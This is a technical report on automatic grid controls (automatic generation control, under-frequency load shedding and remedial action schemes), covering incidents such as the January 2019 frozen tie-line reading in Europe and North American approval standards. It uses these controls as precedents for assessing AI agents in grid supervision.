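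AGC also commonly suspends itself when frequency or ACE moves beyond a set limit. After a very large disturbance, the grid may have split into separate pieces, and orders to restore the scheduled exchanges could overload the remaining lines. PowerWorld's *Available Generation Control (AGC) Modeling*, a manual for simulation software, describes a "panic mode" that begins when frequency crosses a set value. Operators can also suspend AGC themselves at any time and instruct power stations by telephone.

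### How regulators score it

NERC scores each balancing authority on whether its errors help or harm the grid's frequency. The score for each minute, called CPS1, is:

CPS1 = 100 × (2 − (ACE × frequency error) / (−10B × ε²))

The frequency error is Fa − Fs. The constant ε is a target for how much frequency may vary from minute to minute, and is 0.018 Hz on the eastern grid. An area scores 200% when either its ACE or the frequency error is zero. The area in the example is 70 MW short while frequency is 0.02 Hz low, so it is adding to the frequency error. If it is on the eastern grid, its score for that minute is −232%. Had frequency been 0.02 Hz too high, an ACE of −70 MW would have helped reduce the error, and the area would have scored 632%. NERC requires an average of at least 100% over any twelve months.

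A good yearly average could still include a dangerous hour, so there is also a limit on ACE that tightens as frequency moves away from its target. At 59.98 Hz, the example area may be up to 146 MW short. At 59.95 Hz, the limit is 58 MW, so a 70 MW shortfall would exceed it. An area may not stay beyond its limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes.

Balancing authorities calculate both measures from ACE, so a wrong tie-line reading that misdirects AGC also makes the score wrong. An area can then do harm for hours while its record looks good.

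### Europe, January 2019: a reading that stopped changing

This happened in continental Europe, where engineers call AGC load-frequency control. The account comes from *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019), an investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators.

At 13:25 on 9 January, a communication link failed between the substations of St. Peter in Austria and Simbach in Germany. The link carried measurements of four tie-lines to the control centre of TenneT, a German grid operator. The equipment sent a new value only when the flow changed, so a dead link looked the same as a steady flow. TenneT's controller kept using the last reading, an export of 723 MW.

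The reading was correct when it froze. German wind output later fell from 34 GW to 4 GW, and the flow on the four lines reversed until Germany was importing up to 330 MW. This made the controller's figure wrong by roughly 1,000 MW. The controller calculated a surplus that did not exist and reduced generation to remove it, leaving TenneT's area short of power even though its ACE showed it in balance.

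Frequency across the continent was about 0.03 Hz too low on average and up to 0.06 Hz too low at worst. By ENTSO-E's rule of thumb, an error of 500 MW lowers frequency by about 0.02 Hz, so an error of 1,000 MW would lower it by about 0.04 Hz, which is closer to the average than to the worst deviation. Such a deviation is not dangerous by itself, and it was mostly below the 0.05 Hz threshold for the existing alarm procedure, but it used up reserves that the grid might need for something else.

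Grid frequency in Europe routinely swings every morning and evening, because electricity trades change on the hour and power stations move to their new schedules faster than demand changes. At 21:02 on 10 January, a large evening swing added to the existing deviation and took frequency down to 49.808 Hz, the furthest from 50 Hz since 2006. Nearly all of Europe's fast reserve was in use. In France, an automatic scheme cut off industrial customers who had agreed to this in advance, 1,250 MW within five seconds and 1,700 MW within thirty, and frequency recovered. ENTSO-E concluded that the grid could not have absorbed another large loss at that moment without further cuts to customers.

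Engineers had been looking for the cause since that morning. Amprion, the German operator that monitors frequency for the northern half of the system, noticed the deviation at 10:00, more than 20 hours after it began. Amprion and its Swiss counterpart, Swissgrid, added up the ACEs and got a positive total, although frequency was low. At least one operator had to be using wrong data, but Amprion and Swissgrid couldn't tell which one from the total.

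TenneT checked its controller at 17:00 and found nothing wrong. The controller took two values for each line as a safeguard, and the two agreed because equipment in the control centre had split a single reading into two. At 23:00, staff telephoned all the neighbouring operators to compare flows. These matched as well, because staff were reading from other meters that still worked, not from the controller's inputs. The next morning they compared the controller's inputs with those other meters, found the difference and corrected it at 09:37. The fault had lasted 44 hours, and correct readings had been available in TenneT's monitoring system throughout.

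Eurelectric (2019), which represents the electricity industry, objected to ENTSO-E's conclusions. It argued that frozen measurements were the actual cause, yet ENTSO-E's main recommendation was about market-driven swings. ENTSO-E's figures give both sides some support. The long-lasting deviation accounted for about 0.06 Hz of the 0.192 Hz drop at 21:02, so the evening swing was the larger part. But such swings happen every day, and the faulty reading made this one unusual.

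### Catching a frozen measurement

ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* (2021) describes how operators responded. The main and backup values for each tie-line must now come from different sources over different communication paths. Other recommended practices include an alarm when a reading stays unchanged for, say, a minute, and a check that the flows into and out of each border substation add up to zero. Staff also check all cross-border readings by hand every day.

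Operators can also compare each reading with the output of a state estimator, a program that uses all available measurements to calculate the most likely flows across the network. This check can fail in the same way as the controller. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* lists a 2022 case in which an estimator kept producing solutions from data that had stopped updating.

A further safeguard uses clock error instead of tie-line readings. A clock that counts the grid's cycles runs slow when frequency is low, so its error is a running total of the frequency deviation. Amprion and Swissgrid, using separate methods, now raise an alarm if this error changes by more than 6 seconds in four hours. A steady deviation of 0.03 Hz would trigger it in under three hours. The 2019 deviation built up slowly, and clocks lost about 29 seconds in the first 20 hours or so, an average of just under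 6 seconds per four hours. The alarm would probably still have alerted Amprion before its staff noticed the problem, though not as early as the steady-deviation example suggests.

Long-lasting deviations still occur. According to ENTSO-E's report on load-frequency control for 2023, they caused continental Europe to miss its frequency quality target that year. Faulty readings are only one possible cause of such deviations.

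### When the software is at fault

In North America, AGC has gone wrong even when every meter worked. Hatch (2023), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes an operator whose AGC sent invalid targets to its power stations after a quarterly update of the network model. Software had introduced an error while converting the model from one format to another. The operator cut demand at pumping stations, told generators on a group call to raise output, and went back to the old model. The resulting advice was to compare old and new databases field by field, including fields that had never caused trouble.

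Smaller mistakes can also keep AGC from responding to changes on the grid. White & Case's *NERC FFT Reports*, a law firm's notes on enforcement cases, describe a Louisiana company that added two new tie-lines to its energy management system but left them out of the ACE calculation, so AGC did not adjust when the flows on those lines changed. White & Case's *NERC Case Notes* describe a Colorado utility where someone mistakenly switched AGC to a mode that controls only interchange, without the frequency term.

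AGC can also stop altogether. NERC's *Loss of Automatic Generation Control During Routine Update* (2020) describes an operator with two control centres, each able to take over from the other. On 10 December 2019, staff installed a weekly update at the second centre, transferred control to it and updated the first. After about 75 minutes, AGC failed at the second centre. The dispatcher switched back to the first centre, but AGC failed there too, four minutes after the first failure.

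The program crashed while writing an alarm message that was too long. A programmer had made room for an extra digit in each of two numbers, which lengthened the message from 79 characters to 81, and the software had space for only 80. The fault had not appeared during more than an hour of normal running because the alarm appears only after a large change in one particular value. The backup protected against a fire or a power cut at one site, but both sites were running the same new code.

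The dispatcher phoned the power stations and told them to hold their current output. This was a reasonable stopgap because governors don't depend on AGC and kept working. NERC recommends running new code in parallel with the old before giving it control, and waiting before installing it at the other centre.

### How far AGC resembles an AI agent

AGC is the existing control most similar to an agent that continually supervises a grid. It takes in measurements from a wide area and directs many power stations all day without approval for each step. A developer can fairly cite it as proof that grid operators already accept this kind of automatic control.

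AGC differs from an AI agent in how it chooses actions. It applies one formula to reduce one number, and it issues one kind of order. It can't reinterpret its goal, try a different tool or decide that switching a line would work better. AGC could therefore serve as a close precedent for an agent that can only move enrolled generators within agreed ranges, but not for one that also switches lines. The six questions cover the rest of the comparison.

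1. What does it measure? AGC uses frequency, tie-line flows and generator output. Its inputs are numerous, but all are numbers with a known physical meaning, so engineers can test them against each other. They can't test a maintenance note in the same way.
2. What makes it act? It acts on an ACE that remains after smoothing. The same inputs, settings and recent history produce the same orders.
3. Which actions are open to it, and how large are they? Each order is a small change in output. Small changes in the same direction add up, to about 1,000 MW in January 2019.
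4. How fast does it act, and can a person stop it? Orders go out every few seconds and take effect over minutes, so operators have time to intervene. In 2019 that time was of no use for the first 20 hours, because nobody knew there was a problem.
5. What follows if it acts wrongly or fails to act, and what stands behind it? A wrong order uses up reserves across the whole grid. Governors and load-shedding relays provide real backup, because they measure frequency for themselves and don't use AGC's data.
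6. Who approves, tests and re-approves it, and who investigates afterwards? The balancing authority tests its own software, and NERC sets standards for the data and the results. The records can be complete. Jaleeli, VanSlyck and Kelley (1989), in *A comprehensive shakedown of an automatic generation control process*, describe a system with about 200 variables and a two-second cycle, which produced some 180,000 values in half an hour, and they set out a method for examining them all.

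## Under-frequency load shedding: cutting customers off to save the system

Governors and AGC can replace lost power only while other generators have spare capacity. Once that runs out, frequency keeps falling until demand drops. Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS), called low frequency demand disconnection (LFDD) in Great Britain, reduces demand by cutting off whole districts.

Nobody asks the people in those districts first. The justification is that the whole system could otherwise collapse. Power stations can't run at low frequency for long, because turbine blades vibrate at speeds they were not built for and the station's pumps and fans slow down. British rules require generators to stay connected down to 47 Hz, but for only 20 seconds once frequency is below 47.5 Hz. Below 47 Hz they may disconnect to protect themselves, and each disconnection deepens the shortage. At that point, the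 collapse of the whole system is likely to be inevitable, according to Bell (2026) in *Review of NESO’s frequency containment provisions*, a study for the British energy regulator Ofgem. Everyone would then lose power, including the people load shedding would have cut off, and restarting the whole grid takes much longer than reconnecting a district.

### How fast frequency falls

When a power station fails, this formula gives the initial rate at which frequency falls:

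df/dt = (lost power × nominal frequency) / (2 × stored kinetic energy)

Suppose 1,000 MW fails on a 50 Hz system whose spinning machines store 200,000 megawatt-seconds of energy.

df/dt = (1,000 × 50) / (2 × 200,000) = 0.125 Hz per second

The 2 is there because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the energy. Here 2% is 4,000 megawatt-seconds, which covers a shortfall of 1,000 MW for four seconds. Frequency falls by 1%, or 0.5 Hz, in those four seconds, which again gives 0.125 Hz per second.

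If nothing responded and frequency kept falling at the same rate, it would reach 48.8 Hz, where British load shedding starts, after 9.6 seconds, and 47 Hz after 24 seconds. In practice, governors and batteries respond well within that time, and motors draw a little less power as they slow down, so a loss of this size should not lead to load shedding. A larger loss leaves less time because the rate is proportional to the missing power.

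People can't act this quickly. Under National Grid ESO's *The Serviced Grid Code* (2023), an edition of the technical rules for everyone connected to the British transmission system, a distribution company told to disconnect customers has two minutes to begin and five minutes to finish. Control room staff must first notice the problem, decide what to do and issue the instruction.

Falling inertia is also shortening the time available. In May 2026, Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) allowed the minimum stored energy on the British system to fall from 120,000 to 102,000 megawatt-seconds. An earlier decision had lowered it from 140,000. At the new minimum, a loss of 1,000 MW lowers frequency by 0.245 Hz per second, and the 9.6 seconds fall to 4.9.

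Batteries made this acceptable to Ofgem. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which took over from National Grid ESO in 2024, pays them to deliver their full response within about a second of measuring a large drop in frequency. NESO will buy an extra 200 MW of this service and expects the lower minimum to save up to £96 million a year. According to its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026), frequency should reach 48.8 Hz about once in 30 years under the new policy.

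### Choosing the stages

A relay that measures only frequency can't determine how much power is missing, so engineers divide load shedding into stages. If the first cut is too small, frequency falls to the next threshold and triggers another cut. E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a report from a committee of government, regulator and industry, lists the nine British stages and gives the size of each as a percentage of winter peak demand.

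| Stage | Frequency (Hz) | England and Wales | Southern Scotland | Northern Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.80 | 5% | – | – |
| 2 | 48.75 | 5% | – | – |
| 3 | 48.70 | 10% | – | – |
| 4 | 48.60 | 7.5% | – | 10% |
| 5 | 48.50 | 7.5% | 10% | – |
| 6 | 48.40 | 7.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | 48.20 | 7.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 48.00 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 47.80 | 5% | – | – |
| Total | | 60% | 40% | 40% |

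The first threshold has to be low enough to give generators and batteries a chance to correct the frequency without cutting anyone off. NESO aims to keep frequency above 49.2 Hz after the failure of any single generating unit, which leaves a margin of 0.4 Hz above the first threshold. The last threshold has to be high enough for the relays to act before power stations start to disconnect. The lowest British stage was at 47.0 Hz until 2007, when engineers raised it to 47.8 Hz because they feared the later stages would not cut demand quickly enough in an extreme event.

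Designers choose block sizes to cover a range of shortages. If every stage operates and demand still exceeds supply, frequency keeps falling to 47 Hz. A scheme can also shed slightly too little load, so that frequency stops falling but stays low while batteries run down and generators approach their time limits. Bigger blocks avoid this, but they cut off more people than necessary when the shortage is small.

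The delay before a relay acts involves a similar compromise. The relay needs a few cycles to measure frequency reliably, since a nearby fault can distort the voltage and briefly look like a change in frequency. The breaker then takes time to open. Meanwhile, frequency keeps falling and may reach the next threshold before the first cut takes effect.

Suppose demand is 30,000 MW, the first two stages each disconnect 1,500 MW, and the relay and breaker together take 0.2 seconds to act. Reserves are exhausted, and the system is 1,400 MW short when frequency falls to 48.8 Hz and triggers the first stage, which should be enough. With 200,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, frequency falls another 0.035 Hz before the breakers open and stops at about 48.77 Hz, so the second stage isn't triggered. With 102,000 megawatt-seconds, it falls 0.069 Hz to about 48.73 Hz, which is below the second threshold,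 and another 1,500 MW of customers lose power although the first stage had already covered the shortage.

Generation now exceeds demand by 1,600 MW, and frequency rises at about 0.4 Hz per second until power stations reduce their output. Bell warns that at around 52 Hz enough generators could disconnect to turn high frequency into low frequency extremely rapidly. Spacing the load-shedding stages further apart would make excessive cuts less likely, but fewer stages would then fit above the low frequency at which generators disconnect.

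The Grid Code also requires the cuts to be spread reasonably evenly across the points where distribution companies take power from the transmission network. Making all the cuts in one region would send its unused power across the network and could overload lines. Even with this spread, frequency differs slightly from place to place during a disturbance, and Bell notes that relays can operate in one region and not in another.

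### Testing by simulation

Technicians can check each load-shedding relay by feeding it an artificial signal. But nobody can lower the frequency of a live grid to test the whole scheme, so only a simulation can show whether the relays, generators and batteries will work together.

In North America, NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* standard (PRC-006) builds the rules around such simulations. It doesn't prescribe one set of stages for the continent. Instead, the planning coordinators, organisations that study the future needs of each region, identify parts of the grid that could split off as islands and design a scheme that would keep them running. The scheme has to cope with an imbalance of up to 25%, calculated as:

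imbalance = (load − generation) / load

An island with 10,000 MW of load and 7,500 MW of generation is at this limit. In the simulation, frequency has to stay between a lower and an upper curve for 60 seconds, or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz, so a scheme can fail by shedding too much load as well as too little. The ratio of voltage to frequency also has to stay within limits, because high voltage at low frequency can overheat transformers and generators.

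Planning coordinators must repeat this assessment at least every five years and update their relay database every year. If an island forms and frequency falls far enough to start load shedding, they have a year to assess how the scheme performed. If they find deficiencies, they must consider them in a new design assessment within two years of the event.

Britain has had no comparable cycle. NESO dates the last full review of the British scheme to 2001, when there was far less generation on local networks. The 2007 change and two studies since 2019 dealt with parts of the problem. Wrong settings can also go unnoticed for years in a control that hardly ever operates. In 2019, relays in Scotland disconnected 22 MW at 48.8 Hz, although no Scottish stage should have started at so high a frequency. The company found the incorrect setting only because of the event.

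### Who loses power first

A relay has a fraction of a second to act and no information about the people it will cut off, so people must choose between districts beforehand. In Britain, the Grid Code, a public document, sets the frequency thresholds and the share of demand to disconnect at each one, and Ofgem approves changes to it. The code does not name districts, so each distribution company decides which circuits to disconnect at each threshold. Every year, the company reports the settings and the amount of demand they cover to the system operator.

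Hospitals, railways and other essential services have no right to protection from automatic load shedding. They have some protection in a long fuel or power shortage, when the government can order planned cuts by rota and companies try to spare designated sites. Automatic shedding is cruder because a relay may trip a whole substation, including a hospital and the streets around it. In 2019 it cut off two hospitals, which switched to their own generators. E3C advised essential services to have their own plans for such an outage.

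Distribution companies consider who is on a circuit when they place relays, but only informally. Scott and Cunningham (2021), in *System HILP Event Demand Disconnection (SHEDD)*, looked at ranking substations by the value of lost load, a monetary estimate of what a secure supply is worth to customers. They recommended using this estimate only to break ties, because the figures depend on too many assumptions. National Grid ESO's *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (2022), on the same project, judged the informal approach suitable for a last-resort scheme. The informal approach is practical, but outsiders can check little of it.

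The moral case for the scheme is that the people it cuts off would have lost power anyway, and for longer, if the grid had collapsed. This is convincing only when a collapse was coming. Nobody can be sure of that at 48.8 Hz, and waiting for certainty would mean acting too late, so some unnecessary cuts are part of the design. The case is also weaker for the second 1,500 MW in the example above, because disconnecting it helped nobody.

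Load shedding also raises a question of fairness, because the districts in stage 1 bear the risk every time. Customers who have sold the right to disconnect them, like the French industrial users in January 2019, usually go first because their contracts set a higher frequency. Everyone else in an early stage has neither agreed to be there nor been paid for it. If a shortage lasts, the system operator can order cuts elsewhere and reconnect the same amount of demand in the first districts. The technical reason given in the code is to make the relays ready for another fall in frequency, but the swap also shares out the hardship. From December 2025 to January 2026, NESO consulted on amending the code to include a protocol for rotating such cuts.

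The companies remain accountable for what happens afterwards. In 2019, two of them reconnected customers before the system operator told them to, which could have endangered the recovery. According to Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), they acknowledged a technical breach and agreed to pay £1.5 million between them.

### Circuits that supply power

When a relay trips a feeder (the circuit that serves a district), it also disconnects any solar panels, batteries or small wind farms there. Load shedding was introduced when there were few of these.

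Suppose the customers on a feeder use 20 MW and their solar panels produce 18 MW. Cutting off the feeder leaves all of them without power but reduces the shortage on the grid by only 2 MW. If the panels produce 25 MW, the feeder is exporting 5 MW, and cutting it off makes the shortage 5 MW worse. Disconnecting a battery reduces the shortage if the battery is charging and adds to it if the battery is discharging.

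The relay can't detect the difference because, as Scott and Cunningham point out, the British scheme measures only voltage, from which a relay can calculate frequency but not the direction of power flow. The 60% total describes a cold winter peak, and the same relays might remove much less net demand on a sunny afternoon in May. According to E3C, the first stage disconnected about 900 MW of demand in 2019 and probably also disconnected about 550 MW of small generation.

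National Grid ESO's project began with eight possible remedies, including shedding by smart meter and triggers based on the rate of change of frequency, and shortlisted three:

- **Better settings.** Engineers would recalculate the thresholds, blocks and delays for existing relays. Scott and Cunningham estimated that this would take one to two years, at little cost.
- **Blocking during export.** A relay would ignore low frequency while its feeder was supplying power. Other relays in many substations already detect the direction of flow, but the Grid Code would need new rules. The estimate was two to four years.
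- **Smaller areas.** Companies would move the tripping from whole substations to individual lower-voltage circuits and combine this with blocking. It would take five to seven years and cost much more.

The project rated better settings as the easiest remedy to introduce, but settings alone can't stop a relay from tripping a feeder that is exporting. Blocking the relay when a feeder exports doesn't help with one that uses 20 MW and produces 18, because it is still importing and tripping it sheds only 2 MW net. Smaller areas would let a company cut off a street without solar panels and spare the solar farm next to it. Blocking relays also leaves fewer circuits to shed, so a company might struggle to find enough demand to cut on a sunny day.

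British reform has been slow. E3C called for a fundamental review of the scheme in January 2020. NESO now plans to start one in 2026 and will probably continue it into 2027, covering thresholds, stages, regional effects and small generators. Regular reviews will follow. Bell had wanted the review finished in 2026 because he questioned whether the present scheme could stop a collapse on a grid with low inertia and a lot of distributed generation. NESO estimates that load shedding will start once in 30 years, but that estimate doesn't cover how likely it is to succeed. Ofgem has approved lower inertia before anyone has completed a full review of this last line of defence.

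European law addresses some of these problems. *Measures of the System Defence Plan*, part of the EU's emergency rules that Britain also retains in its law, requires generators to raise their output before load shedding starts, if frequency is falling slowly enough to allow it. The rules also require network companies to disconnect as little generation as possible. Related rules allow relays to respond to the rate of change of frequency as well as its level, so that they can act earlier in a fast fall. None of this helps when the original problem isn't a shortage of power, as in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, when load shedding operated but could not stop a collapse that had begun with high voltage.

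In North America, the binding standard PRC-006 leaves planners to work out how small generators affect their schemes. A non-binding 2021 NERC guideline, *Recommended Approaches for UFLS Program Design with Increasing Penetrations of DERs*, advises them to study times of high solar output as well as high demand.

### The six questions

Load shedding is the precedent to examine when a developer argues that grids already let machines harm customers.

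1. What does it measure? It measures frequency at one substation. A communications failure can't mislead it, but it has no information about who or what is on the feeder.
2. What makes it act? Frequency has to stay below a published threshold for a set time. An outsider with a recording of the frequency can work out afterwards which relays should have operated.
3. Which actions are open to it, and how large are they? A relay can only open its own breakers, and it can't close them again. All the relays together can disconnect 60% of winter peak demand in England and Wales.
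4. How fast does it act, and can a person stop it? It acts within a fraction of a second, and nobody can step in. People control the settings beforehand and the reconnection afterwards.
5. What follows if it acts wrongly or fails to act, and what stands behind it? One faulty relay cuts off a district needlessly or leaves a small gap that the next stage can fill. If the whole scheme fails, only the plan for restarting the grid remains.
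6. Who approves, tests and re-approves it, and who investigates afterwards? Regulators approve the rules and named companies apply them. North American planners must repeat their simulations every five years, whereas Britain has gone a quarter of a century without a full review.

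## Remedial action schemes: planned emergency actions and how they are approved

Engineers build a remedial action scheme (RAS) for one emergency they have foreseen, whereas under-frequency load shedding responds to any large shortage of power, whatever caused it. A RAS may trip generators, cut off customers or reconfigure the network. Older documents call such schemes special protection systems.

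Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, count 552 schemes in North America, just over half of them on the western grid. The standard their paper describes, which both helped draft, sets out how owners, planners and grid overseers must approve, test and re-examine a scheme.

### A worked case

Suppose a power station sends 1,600 MW to a city over two identical lines, 800 MW on each. Each line can carry 1,000 MW. If lightning disables one line, all 1,600 MW moves to the other, 60% over its limit. The scheme prevents this by tripping 600 MW of generation as soon as that line opens. The remaining line carries 1,000 MW, and no customers lose power.

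Governors and AGC replace the missing 600 MW, as they would after any generator failure. Based on NERC's figures for a 1,000 MW loss, scaled to 600 MW, frequency would at first settle about 0.03 Hz low on the large eastern grid and 0.09 Hz low in Texas. Neither drop is close to large enough to trigger load shedding.

The scheme has to act quickly because relays could trip the overloaded line long before it overheats. The loadability rule prevents relays from tripping a line at loads up to 150% of its rating, but this line would be at 160%. If it tripped as well, the power station would be cut off and the grid would lose all 1,600 MW.

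### Arming, detection, logic and action

Arming makes the scheme ready to act. While the two lines carry less than 1,000 MW between them, losing one does no harm and the scheme should stay unarmed. Above that level it is armed, and the flow determines how much generation it will trip. If it trips generation in blocks of 200 MW, it needs to trip three blocks at a flow of 1,600 MW but only two at 1,300 MW. Operators arm some schemes by hand, while others arm automatically when a measurement passes a set level. An automatic scheme can therefore be in service but unarmed, so control room operators need to see both whether it is in service and whether it is armed.

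The detection step confirms that a line has opened. A switch attached to each circuit breaker indicates the breaker's position, and engineers often combine this with a second sign, such as current dropping to almost nothing, so that one faulty contact isn't mistaken for a lost line. The scheme in the example is event-based, because a particular outage triggers it. Condition-based schemes respond to a measured condition, such as an overload, and may not need a particular outage.

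The logic matches the event to an action. It can be a few relay contacts wired together or a programmable controller with a table of outages and flow levels. Engineers fill in every row of the table beforehand.

The action in this case is a trip signal to the generators' breakers, which may be far from where the scheme detected the outage. In NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes*, the standard PRC-012-2, the drafting team advises that noise or a failed communication link should never be able to trigger a scheme. It also asks owners to discuss how well any link without predictable timing will perform.

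### Why owners want them

Without the scheme, the N-1 rule would limit the two lines to a combined 1,000 MW, because either one has to be able to carry everything if the other fails. With the scheme, they can carry 1,600 MW. If the extra 600 MW flows for 2,000 hours a year and is $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than the alternative, it saves $24 million a year. A third line would also raise the limit, but it would cost far more than a controller and communication equipment and could take many years to build.

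However, the grid now depends on the scheme. Losing a line at 1,000 MW was harmless even without automation, but at 1,600 MW it is harmless only if the scheme works. The drafting team's main argument for an independent review is that an owner may install a scheme for economic advantage and not see the risks it creates for others.

### Approval before service

Enforceable rules for approving schemes are fairly recent. In 2007 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves reliability standards in the United States, declined to approve three earlier standards because they required regional bodies to review schemes without specifying what a review should contain. The regions kept their own processes, and several used their own definitions. FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017) approved an enforceable standard, PRC-012-2, which took effect on 1 January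 2021.

| Step | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Submit documents | Owner | Before the scheme enters service |
| Review the scheme | Reliability coordinator | Four months, or an agreed schedule |
| Resolve every issue found | Owner | Before approval |
| Evaluate the scheme again | Planning coordinator | Every five years |
| Analyse each operation or failure to operate | Owner | 120 days, or an agreed schedule |
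| Submit a corrective plan for any deficiency | Owner | Six months |
| Carry out a functional test | Owner | Every six years, or twelve for limited impact |
| Update the database of schemes | Reliability coordinator | Every twelve months |

The owner's documents describe the emergencies the scheme is designed to handle, the actions it will take and the studies that support it, with their dates. They also cover what happens if a component fails, how the scheme could affect other automatic controls, how the owner will test it and which planned changes to the grid will affect it. If several companies own parts of a scheme, each is responsible for its part.

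The reliability coordinator oversees the security of a wide area of the grid in real time. The drafting team chose it as reviewer because it can see into neighbouring areas and is less likely than the owner or a local planner to have an interest in the scheme. The team recommends a review panel of specialists in planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment. The coordinator makes the final decision, and the owner can't put the scheme into service until every issue is resolved. The standard sets no deadline for the owner's response because a late response delays the owner's own scheme.

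Bonneville, a federal agency that sells and transmits power in the Pacific Northwest, told FERC that four months was too long for a review. Reviews in the West took two weeks, and Bonneville asked for a four-week limit. FERC kept the four-month limit so that it would be the same across the continent, and noted that the parties to a review can agree on a different schedule.

### What planners check every five years

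Planning coordinators have to evaluate each scheme at least every five years, because changes to the grid can make it ineffective or dangerous. For example, if demand grows in a district that a scheme cuts off, the same breakers will disconnect more load than the designers intended.

The evaluation first covers whether the scheme still solves the problem it was built for and whether it avoids adverse interactions with other schemes and with protection and control systems. Two further tests cover faults in the scheme itself.

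One test is for inadvertent operation, such as a single faulty component making the scheme trip 600 MW while both lines are healthy. The grid has to remain stable, without cascading outages, and equipment loading and voltages must stay within limits. A grid that can survive losing a larger power station would probably pass.

The other test is for a component that fails when the scheme is needed. If a line opens and one relay in the scheme doesn't respond, the grid still has to meet the same requirements as if the scheme had worked. The owner can duplicate equipment or arm more generation than necessary. In the worked case, arming 800 MW instead of 600 would leave enough if one 200 MW block failed to trip. The planner also has to check that losing all 800 MW would be harmless, since all four blocks might trip. People can serve as the backup if they have time to act before equipment exceeds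 its limits.

These tests correspond to security and dependability in protective relays, and adding a second controller involves the same trade-off as adding a second relay. Henneberg and Erwin suggest two-out-of-three voting where a false operation would be especially harmful.

Both tests cover only cases where one component is broken and the rest work, so they don't cover a mistake in the logic, which would be present in every copy of the controller. Catching such a mistake depends on the original review, the functional tests and the analysis of real events.

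### After an operation, and between operations

After a scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should have, its owner must determine whether the right conditions triggered it, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem, and whether it caused any unintended or adverse effects. A scheme that works exactly as designed can still be deficient on the last two points.

The owner has 120 days for the analysis and six months for the corrective plan, so about ten months can pass before the plan is due. The standard sets no fixed date for finishing the repair, because the plan contains its own timetable. The owner's incentive to finish is that operators may have to restrict the grid until the scheme works again. In the worked case, they would limit the two lines to 1,000 MW, and the owner would lose the whole benefit of the scheme until it was repaired.

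According to Henneberg and Erwin, the failure of one of two duplicate schemes is not an incorrect operation if the other works, and a failure to arm is not one if nothing happened that called for action. A list of incorrect operations therefore leaves out near misses that might have been serious under different conditions.

Owners run functional tests to find hidden faults between events. They simulate the inputs and check that the controller, with its real settings, orders the right action in the expected time. Testing everything at once could mean tripping real generators, so owners may test a scheme in segments. If the scheme operates correctly in a real event, that counts as a test of the segments involved. Some regions had required much more frequent tests, but the drafting team considered a six-year interval a reasonable balance between the cost of testing and the risk of an undiscovered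 fault.

The first full cycle is not yet over. Coyne (2026), in *Standards Update*, gives deadlines of 1 January 2026 for the first evaluations of existing schemes and 1 January 2027 for the first functional tests, except for limited-impact schemes. NERC's draft *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) lists no project to revise the standard. Regions can still add their own criteria. According to IESO's *Summary of Changes to NPCC Regional Reliability Reference Directory # 7* (2025), revised criteria in the Northeast now require an operations centre staffed around the clock to have a separate alarm for a scheme's direct-current supply.

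### Schemes of limited impact

A scheme has limited impact if it could not cause or contribute to a collapse of the wider grid, either by operating wrongly or by failing to operate. The standard lists the forms this collapse could take, including cascading outages, uncontrolled separation and voltage collapse. Because the test includes the word "contribute", a scheme can fail it even if it could not cause a blackout alone.

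The owner can propose this status, but the reliability coordinator decides whether to grant it. Schemes that have it are exempt from the tests for inadvertent operation and component failure, and owners can test them half as often. Planners still have to confirm the status every five years. A typical example is a scheme that relieves one overloaded line and that studies show would affect only a small, known area if it failed.

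Under the older western rules, a scheme counted as local only if the grid would lose less than 1,000 MW of generation and less than 300 MW of load when it failed. The scheme in the worked case probably wouldn't qualify, because the grid would lose 1,600 MW of generation if the scheme failed and the second line tripped.

Bonneville and ITC, a transmission company, wanted NERC to define "limited impact" in its glossary. Bonneville proposed that a limited-impact scheme could affect only its owner's local area, not a neighbour's part of the main grid. NERC and the utilities' trade association replied that schemes differ too much for one definition, and FERC agreed. Coordinators therefore have room for judgement, and two of them could treat similar schemes differently. Schemes already classed as local in regional reviews in the West or the Northeast received limited-impact status automatically.

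### When a change needs a new approval

Owners need a new approval before they put a "functionally modified" scheme into service. There are five kinds of functional modification:

- a change to the conditions or outages the scheme monitors
- a change to the actions it takes
- a change of hardware beyond like-for-like replacement
- a change of logic beyond correcting existing errors
- a change to the amount of redundancy

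Suppose a company connects a new substation partway along one of the two lines in the worked case. The scheme now has to monitor three line sections instead of two and recognise which one is out. Its owner has to submit the changes for review even if the scheme still trips the same generators. A new microprocessor relay doesn't need review if it performs only the functions of the old one, but it does if the owner uses it to add logic. It would be hard to show that a replacement model in an AI agent performs only the functions of the old one.

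Changing only the level at which a scheme arms or acts isn't a functional modification, so an owner can lower the arming level from 500 to 450 MW, for example, without a new approval. This saves work on small adjustments, but wrong settings were the largest cause of protection misoperations in the West in 2024. The exemption for correcting errors has a similar weakness. A small coding change caused the AGC failure of December 2019, and few people would have expected that change to need a new review. Owners therefore still need their own checks for changes that don't need approval under the standard.

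### The Southwest blackout of September 2011

On the afternoon of 8 September 2011, a 500 kV line in Arizona tripped. It had tripped before, most recently that July, without starting a cascade. This time, according to the official inquiry by FERC and NERC (2012), the outage led to a blackout that cut power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Baja California, Mexico, some for up to 12 hours.

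The line was part of a main route for power from Arizona to San Diego, which was importing almost half its electricity. The power moved to weaker networks further north, where transformers, lines and generators overloaded and tripped. Soon the only remaining route into San Diego was Path 44, a group of five lines running south from the San Onofre nuclear power station. The overload there triggered an automatic scheme that separated San Diego from the network to the north. San Onofre's reactors also went offline, and the 11-minute disturbance ended with San Diego and Baja California completely blacked out.

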